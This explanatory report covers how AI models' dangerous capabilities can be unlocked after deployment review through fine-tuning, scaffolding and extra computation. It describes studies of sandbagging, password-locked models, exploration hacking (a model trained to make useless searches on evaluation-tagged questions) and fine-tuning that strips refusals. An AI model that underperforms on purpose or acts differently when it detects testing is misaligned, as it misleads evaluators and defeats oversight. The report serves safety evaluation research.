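# Evaluating AI systems whose capabilities can be unlocked after deployment review

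## What a deployment review tests and what can change afterwards

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before its developer releases it. Testers try to find out what the model can do, focusing on abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. But the testers examine the model in a particular form, which can change after release. A developer may relax a filter, a customer may connect the model to new software, and someone with a copy may train it further. Any of these changes can bring out abilities that did not appear in the tests.

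Developers test their own models, and government bodies also test some of them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the government testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024 and were still active, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

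This kind of access depends largely on the developers' consent. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the agreements but does not mention a power to block a release. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the AI Security Institute, the equivalent body in Britain, would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

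Testers often receive a different version of a model from the one customers use. Developers frequently give CAISI versions whose safeguards (measures that stop people from using an ability the model has) have been reduced or removed. Testers may also use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes prompting such a version as one common way to measure dangerous abilities, alongside training the model on the dangerous task itself. Any account of a review's findings therefore has to specify which version was tested.

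### The model and the configuration

The core of a large language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and scores every possible next piece of text. Training sets the function's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those scores. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), identifies the model with this function alone. They treat everything around it as background conditions, including the rule for picking the next piece of text from the scores, the hidden instructions that precede a user's first message, the filters on requests and answers, and the outside programs that run code the model has written. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and that very elaborate surrounding software might deserve to count as part of a new model.

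In this report, a configuration means a model together with its safeguards, tools, settings and access rules. The same weights can be used in many configurations. This definition is useful to reviewers because a developer can change everything around the weights in an afternoon, while the weights themselves can stay fixed for months.

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show in its reviewed configuration but can show after a change that takes far fewer resources than training a new model. Unlocking is any change after review that makes a latent capability usable. Unlocking has happened often enough to worry people who design tests. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes many cases, some long after a model's first release.

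Who can perform an unlock depends mostly on access. The developer can do nearly anything, including retraining the model, switching off a filter or allowing more computation per question. An approved customer, such as a security firm the developer has vetted, can use a configuration with looser safeguards than the public gets. Any customer can change the prompt, which Harding and Sharadin point out is all a customer can change on an ordinary chat website. A customer who connects through a programming interface can also write scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts. Anyone who has the weights can do whatever the developer could, within the limits of their money and skill. This includes every user of an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, and would include anyone who stole a model's weights. The developer cannot recall downloaded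 weights, though it can close a customer's account.

### What it is for a model to have an ability

Harding and Sharadin offer a definition of capability that can be used to decide whether a model still has a dangerous ability when a filter blocks every dangerous answer. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across a range of test questions, the model's output succeeds at the task whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

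They put "tried" in scare quotes and give it a behavioural test. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would fail the test, even though its answer was correct. The test also catches a model that has only memorised the answers to a benchmark.

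On this account, a perfect filter leaves the ability in place. The model and filter together cannot produce the harmful output, but the model alone still can. Philosophers call such an ability "masked", and their usual example is a vase in thick bubble wrap, which is still fragile. Harding and Sharadin treat most refusal training the same way. In their view, it changes how often the model attempts a harmful task but barely changes how often those attempts succeed. As evidence, they cite how easily further training or a clever prompt undoes the refusals.

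The account has a weakness, which its proponents acknowledge. If refusal training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to attempt a task, most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest requiring that the attempt be "practically available", meaning that the model has some real probability of making it. This works, but it makes having an ability a matter of degree, because probability comes in degrees.

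### Eliciting an ability and creating one

Further training raises a harder question because it changes the model's weights. If the model performs better afterwards, the training may have brought out a capability it already had or created a new one. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean their own effort to get a model's best performance on a task. In the debate about training, the term has the narrower meaning of bringing out an existing capability, as opposed to creating one.

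*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines both terms using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours already in that set more frequent, while creation enlarges the set.

The mathematics shows how much elicitation can do by itself. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Take two possible answers, a and b. At the theoretical optimum,

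log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

where p is an answer's probability before training, q its probability afterwards, R its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the correct answer starts out a thousand times rarer than the usual wrong one, and earns one more point of reward. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. With β at 0.2 the reward adds 5, which is too little, and the correct answer stays about seven times rarer. With β at 0.1 it adds 10, and the correct answer becomes about 22 times more common. A tester who saw the model only before and after could easily take this for a new ability, although training had only shifted the odds between answers the model could already give.

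If p(a) is zero, no finite reward helps, but this is rarely the case because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. Li and Liu therefore define reach by a budget. An answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is accessible to someone who can draw and check ten thousand, but hardly accessible to someone who draws ten. Their scale runs from behaviour the model already produces reliably, through rare successes and tasks that require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, to tasks for which the model has no starting material at all. Search, tools or new information can move a model along this scale, but shifting probability among its possible outputs cannot take it all the way to the end.

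Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, goes further and argues that we can't say whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities without specifying the state of the model it starts from. She trained three small language models separately on two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string one place to the left and adding three to its first digit (going back to zero after nine). All three could then do either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, with 64 attempts at each, so a reviewer would have given all three a score of zero. Qu then put them through the same reinforcement learning. Two stayed at zero and the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48 per cent on first attempts. Gemma improved because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 tries before this training, which gave reinforcement learning enough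 correct answers to reward.

The other two models matter more for a reviewer. When Qu added 100 worked examples of combined operations before the reinforcement learning, they reached 45 and 31 per cent. By Li and Liu's criterion this looks like creation, since new information enabled the models to do something that sampling had never found. These are toy problems and very small models, and Qu does not claim that the percentages carry over to anything larger. Still, the case is enough to refute the assumption that creating an ability always takes a lot of new data.

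On average, eliciting an ability a model already has takes less training than teaching it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much usable information training puts into a model. The measure, in bits, is the model's total error in predicting the training answers, each scored just before the model learns from it, minus the error the trained model would make on the same number of new examples. If the model already has the ability, one example may be enough, because the example only has to show which task is wanted. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem". If the model has to see n separate concepts before it can generalise, and examples arrive at random, it needs roughly n log n examples, or about 520 for a hundred concepts. In experiments across several model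 families, *Bits That Count* finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching.

The measure does not sharply separate latent abilities from absent ones, since a different training method applied to the same model and data can give a different number of bits. Donoway and colleagues observe that a latent ability and an absent one can start from identical scores, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart with an ordinary test either.

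### Attainable capability

Someone who wants to misuse a model has reason to care whether they can get an ability with the money, skill and access they have, not which side of the line it falls on. A reviewer trying to anticipate them has reason to ask the same question. Some developers already reason this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, quotes one policy under which elicitation effort should match the resources of the people the developer is worried about. Its reviewers scored the policy 75 per cent on this point and wanted to know what resources the company had in mind.

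The distinction between eliciting an ability and creating one still helps in estimating the effort required. To teach a model something it lacks, a person must first find or produce the teaching material, which may be the hardest part if the subject is dangerous. But that work is only one part of the total effort. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest using the computation needed for fine-tuning, a short round of further training, as a rough measure of how hard an ability is to bring out.

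Attainable capability is the best performance that someone with a given budget, skill and level of access can reach from a model. Let C(c) be the score of configuration c on some task, and let cost(c) be the expense of getting to c from the configuration on offer. Then

A(B) = the maximum of C(c) over all configurations c with cost(c) ≤ B

A configuration review tests the product as supplied, where B = 0. A platform review sets a larger B and looks for the best score achievable within it. The three configurations below, including their costs and scores, are invented. The task is an imaginary test of breaking into computer systems, scored out of 100, and the reviewer has set the danger threshold at 50.

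| Invented configuration | Who can reach it | Cost to reach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service as supplied, with refusals and filters | Any customer | $0 | 12 |
| Same weights and safeguards, with scaffolding that plans, runs code and retries | Any customer with programming access | $2,000 | 35 |
| Weights fine-tuned on hacking tasks, no filters, same scaffolding | Anyone holding the weights | $40,000 | 68 |

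Here A(0) is 12, A($5,000) is 35 and A($50,000) is 68. The product easily passes a configuration review, and it passes a platform review with a budget of $5,000. With a budget of $50,000, it fails if people can get the weights. For customers of a hosted service who can't, the third row is unavailable and A never exceeds 35, however much they spend. If the developer later publishes the same weights unchanged, A($50,000) rises to 68 for everyone.

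B needs an upper limit, because with a large enough budget a person could train a new model from nothing, and A(B) would then measure the state of the whole field instead of the product under review. Testers can score only the configurations they think to build, so the highest score they record is a lower bound on A(B). Costs also change over time. If someone publishes the method behind the third row along with its code, the $40,000 cost might fall to a few hundred dollars, and a review that was right about a $5,000 budget in the spring would be wrong by the autumn.

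## Unlocking by further training

A language model's original training runs a vast amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights slightly at each step, so that the piece of text that actually came next gets a higher score. Fine-tuning briefly continues this process on a small set of material chosen for one purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the material consists of demonstrations, each pairing a task with a good answer. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers instead. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers to add to them, which takes even less computation.

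Fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It then tried to give some of these models a missing ability by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the original training. This took roughly 17 hours on two graphics chips. It was a heavy attack by the standards of the field, with more training steps than any comparable study the paper lists.

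### Why refusals are easy to undo

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests only near the end of training. By then the model has already absorbed the knowledge in its training text, and refusal training does not erase it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive the hidden abilities.

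OpenAI measured the effect of further training on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a short extra round of training that brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that also included biology material, the model beat the human experts' score of roughly 20 per cent. A reviewer who tested only the released version on these questions would have learned almost nothing about what the model knew.

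Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that this can happen with common, harmless datasets. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology.

This matters for fine-tuning services run by developers. The customer supplies examples, the developer trains and hosts an altered copy of the model, and the weights never leave the developer's computers. The developer can therefore screen the examples and retest the copy before switching it on. But screening does little against accidental erosion of refusals, because the examples contain nothing harmful to find. Without a retest, the developer has little evidence that the copy still refuses harmful requests,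 even if it reviewed the original.

### Models trained to hide an ability

An ordinary test can't distinguish a hidden ability from an absent one, so in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained models with about seven billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and multiple-choice questions.

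For tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative and harder to memorise. The correct letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, which supports their explanation. Demonstrations of one kind of problem often unlocked other kinds too, even when each kind had its own password.

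The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed well below what they could do with the password, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for testing frontier models, because nobody can write good demonstrations of an ability beyond that of human experts. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise a good answer, and it recovered most of the coding ability. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model, imitating a weak model, gave few correct answers to reward. Qu's small models failed for the same reason.

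*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) repeated the exercise with models ten times larger and with testers who did not know which models were locked. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of prompting, reading transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, the testers had classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

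Training was much better at removing the sandbagging than at identifying it. A single correct demonstration of the tested task brought out the full hidden performance of both locked models. But it also raised an honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 percentage points, which the testers mistook for a sign of sandbagging. One of the locked models, Oak, hid its ability only on a set of hacking puzzles. The password raised its score on those puzzles by 13 points, and one demonstration raised it by 35. The extra 22 points are misleading as evidence that Oak was concealing something, but they are relevant to a reviewer who wants to know what a user could get out of it.

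The testers missed Oak during the game. They had no time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, and training Oak on other tasks did not help. One demonstration can be enough, but it has to be of the right task, so a reviewer has to suspect an ability before demonstrating it.

All these locks were artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models could follow a simple rule, answering badly unless given the password, whereas a real model's hidden abilities might depend on context in far more complicated ways. In a toy task, models that they locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Two studies from 2026 made the test harder.

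Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, asked whether testers could recover an ability using only supervisors weaker than the model. They trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90 per cent of cases, and used GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B as supervisors, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. Demonstrations from a moderately weaker supervisor restored nearly full performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, demonstrations were not enough and the model needed a further stage of training. MATS, a research training programme, notes a serious limit of the method in its summary. If the model can tell training from real use, it can perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

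Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, object that existing locked models are too easy to unlock. Success on a weakly locked model is poor evidence that the same method would work on a more strongly locked one. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to find security flaws in code but report only those a weaker overseer would also catch, then trained it again to withstand attempts at recovery. The resulting model resisted ten rounds of persistent questioning and fine-tuning on unrelated material, though it only partly resisted training. Greenblatt's results still show that a hidden ability can take very little training to recover, but they give much weaker grounds for concluding that an ability is absent when fine-tuning fails to find it.

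### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before 2025, developers releasing open-weight models commonly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues argued that this tests the wrong version, since a determined attacker will modify the model. So before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI itself fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

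They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. In the previous section's terms, they were estimating A(B) for that budget, with access to the weights. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, using the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they added web browsing and specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. For hacking, they used 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

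The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

In biology, fine-tuning raised many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and below it on the other three. It still did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's model with browsing by about three to five points.

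Further training hardly improved hacking ability. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach, and training on hacking puzzles did not fix them.

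According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either domain. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release.

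The comparison with rivals was probably stricter on gpt-oss than it looks, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each release is compared only with the last, a long series of small improvements could take open models past the danger threshold without any one release standing out. They therefore recommend assessing absolute risk too.

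The result was also a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues list ways an attacker might do better, including collecting more varied data, building more elaborate software around the model, and restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could exploit this, using a set-up modelled on OpenAI's biology test. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to make vague, useless web searches whenever a tag marked a question as part of an evaluation. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's answers to untagged questions but worsened its answers to tagged ones, even though training rewarded accuracy on both.

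A simpler experiment in the same study shows how this can happen. The training method compares several attempts at each question and reinforces the better ones. Jang and colleagues had taught one model always to choose the shortest option. Its attempts at each question were nearly the same, so there was little to reinforce and its accuracy stayed flat. They had taught another model to pick wrong answers, which varied between attempts, and its accuracy rose from 25 per cent to over 50 per cent.

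Ten steps of supervised fine-tuning on good examples raised performance on the tagged questions from 80 to 98 per cent. A worst-case test should therefore include supervised fine-tuning wherever good demonstrations exist. OpenAI tried this for hacking, with little effect, but describes no similar check for biology. There is no evidence that gpt-oss was holding back capabilities. Jang and colleagues had to train their models to do so, and the frontier models they examined reasoned about such a strategy only when they had enough information about their own training.

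OpenAI's findings about gpt-oss do not carry over to later models. Fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability because its general skills were the bottleneck, and a model without that bottleneck might respond differently. In October 2026, Finke and colleagues cited a report that Claude Mythos Preview surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Open models trail closed ones by six months to a year, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). That paper also stresses the importance of what developers do before release, because releasing weights is irreversible. There is still no agreement on what pre-release checks should treat as unacceptable. As of November 2026, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody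 had set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

### Leaving the material out of the original training

If fine-tuning is so good at reviving what a model has learned, a developer might do better to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text stripped of weapons-related biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version used a small classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

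The researchers measured the missing knowledge with public questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons work. Simple tricks can raise scores on this test, and always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. To prevent this, they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on the weapons-related questions and about as well on everything else.

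The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the 305 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had undone circuit breaking, made no difference to them. These models really do seem to have lacked the ability, so an attacker had to teach it to them.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for very little money. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the training data. The public questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and those were a comparatively harmless substitute for data about an actual weapon. Actual weapons data might be much harder to get, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

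Filtering failed to protect when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason about facts they had not learned. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence the researchers tried. Filtering therefore protects best where the dangerous information is hard to find. If a search engine can find it, a model with a search tool can make up for what its training left out, although the user could also have searched without the model. A developer that keeps its weights private could use this to serve trusted customers, by giving a filtered model a restricted library only when it works for them.

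These were small models with no training as chatbots, and answering multiple-choice questions about facts is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. Later work has refined the method, but still on models far smaller than frontier models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Its largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After filtering, that model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

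Restoring the medical knowledge to a filtered model took up to 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as restoring it to a model that had learned the material and then undergone "unlearning", a treatment meant to remove knowledge after training. Filtering also set larger models back further, but this favourable trend can't simply be extrapolated to frontier models, because larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up as a share of their original training.

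*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression, which pushes the model's weights away from the unwanted material during the original training. The combination made the ability harder to restore in models of up to about one billion weights. According to the paper, suppression without filtering might work less well in a larger model, which could have enough capacity to keep the knowledge anyway.

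The gpt-oss study provides a little evidence from a much larger model, and its results are less promising. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This does not contradict O'Brien's results, because halving the material is a far weaker measure than removing it. But it does mean that a reviewer can learn very little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its training data until someone tests the model.

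## Unlocking by tools, scaffolding and more computation

A model can also perform better without any change to its weights. By itself, a language model only turns text into text, and what else it can do depends on the software around it. It can find and fix its own mistakes if the software runs the code it writes and returns the result, and it can use facts it never learned in training if the software searches the web.

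Scaffolding can also make up for a model's limited memory. A model can read only a certain amount of text at once (its context window), and a long task soon fills it. The scaffolding can save the model's notes to a file or replace the earlier text with a summary.

Longer reasoning helps for a different reason. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing out intermediate steps before answering lets it do more computation and build on earlier results. Many developers let customers choose how much a model reasons, usually through a "reasoning effort" setting.

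The benefit of repeated attempts is a matter of simple probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95 per cent. Someone then has to pick out the successful attempt. This is often easy in hacking, because an attack either gets into the system or doesn't, but in biology it may take a laboratory experiment. Where nobody can check the answers, the software can submit the most common one, which tends to help only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

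Several copies of a model can divide up a task or check one another's work. Checking matters most on long tasks, where small error rates compound. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task only 12 per cent of the time. If a second copy notices every failed step and the first copy gets one more try, the success rate rises to 99 per cent per step and 82 per cent for the whole task. Real checkers miss some errors, so the gain in practice is smaller.

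### One game with and without scaffolding

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests models on puzzle games without instructions. At each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out what the shapes are, what each action does and how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares how the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol played with the official software and with two settings changed.

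On each turn with the official software, the model studied the grid, reasoned privately about what a shape might be, and chose an action. The software carried out the action and deleted the reasoning. On the next turn, the model saw the new grid and a record of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans or ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest part. At one character per square, that left room for about 40 screens.

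The new settings kept the model's reasoning available from one turn to the next and replaced the oldest text with a summary when the record grew too long. The model could now use its second turn to test an idea from its first. OpenAI found that it thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol now solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

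Tools can extend a model's capabilities further. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote its own software for each game when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

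Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a system around this idea in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). The model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against the record of play, and uses it to plan its moves. With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games. The figure is somewhat inflated, because the team replayed any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the public games while designing software to play them. Even so, the same weights' score on these games had risen from 13 to 38 to 95 per cent by the end of July 2026, the month ARC Prize first listed the model's score.

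### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains like these are hard to compare across tasks. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent a bigger or smaller improvement than ten extra points on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

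The definition has four steps. Take a model trained with computation C and measure its score, p. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p\*. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to score p\*. The gain is then

CEG = C′ / C

All the models should use their training computation as efficiently as possible, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts needed.

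Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than training their own models, for cases in which a small model with an enhancement outscored a larger model without it. Such a case gives a lower bound on the gain. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had no tools but had 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train. Since 20C was not enough to match Toolformer's score without tools, C′ must be greater than 20C, and the gain is more than 20.

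This bound relies on GPT-3 having been trained efficiently. Later research found that models of that period were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, so a better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less than 20C. The bound also depends on the test. On another set of questions, the largest model Toolformer beat had taken only about seven times as much computation to train, which supports a much lower bound for the same model and tools.

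The study's estimates for some other enhancements show how much the costs vary.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
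| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

Epoch AI's summary under the same title puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times. The one-time computation required was less than 10 per cent of that used in the original training in every case, and often less than 0.1 per cent. Most enhancements did not increase the computation needed to run the model, but some raised it by up to about 100 times, or 200 for the checker in the table.

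The study estimates that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. A one-time cost of 0.1 per cent of that would be $50,000, which a great many organisations can pay, whereas very few can pay the billion dollars that a training run 20 times as large would cost. Davidson and colleagues concluded that a wide range of people could extend the abilities of frontier models, perhaps in ways the developers had not anticipated.

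A gain of 20 means that the model matches one trained with 20 times the computation on the task measured, not in general. More training improves a model at nearly everything, whereas giving it a calculator improves its arithmetic. InstructGPT, an early version of the training that turns a language model into an assistant, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tasks.

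A very large gain can also mean only that more training does little for the task. For example, a web browser has an infinite compute-equivalent gain on a test of this week's news, because no amount of training computation would give a model knowledge of events that happened after its training. The gain is also infinite when an enhanced model makes no errors on a benchmark that no unenhanced model can finish.

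A reviewer also cannot multiply the gains from separate enhancements together or assume that a larger model would gain the same amount. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, usually helps larger models more. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates together gave a fair idea of how much an enhancement typically adds. The estimates came from ordinary benchmarks, though, and a gain in school mathematics is weak evidence of how much an enhancement would help a model attack a computer network.

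### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR, an evaluation organisation formerly called ARC Evals and unconnected with ARC Prize, tested how much a modest effort could improve a model's performance as an agent, which works through a task one action at a time. The answer would help testers decide how much to allow for improvements after a test, including those that someone might make with stolen weights.

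The 195 tasks came from 12 groups and included writing programs, repairing faulty servers, answering research questions using the web, and making rough numerical estimates. Question-answering and reasoning made up about 60 per cent of the total weight. Only two tasks involved hacking. METR allowed each agent 500,000 tokens per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

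METR first compared models in the same very simple scaffolding, which let them run commands and Python code. The agent completed 5 per cent (±2 points) of the tasks with the raw version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, and 30 per cent (±6 points) with the version released in June 2023, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. This improvement was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffolding.

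It then kept the June model and improved the scaffolding by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to 38 per cent, give or take 6 points.

This 8-point gain was not statistically significant. But if its margin of error is roughly symmetrical and includes zero, it also includes a gain of about 16 points, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has trained the model well for this kind of work, though it still expected a good deal of room for improvement.

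METR may have overestimated the developer's share of the gain, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and kept some groups of tasks only if a stronger agent had solved at least one task in them. It may have underestimated its own share, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and left many obvious techniques untried. Developers had probably also put less work into dangerous tasks than into the ordinary ones METR chose, which would leave easier gains for an attacker. Scaffolding can also lower performance. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

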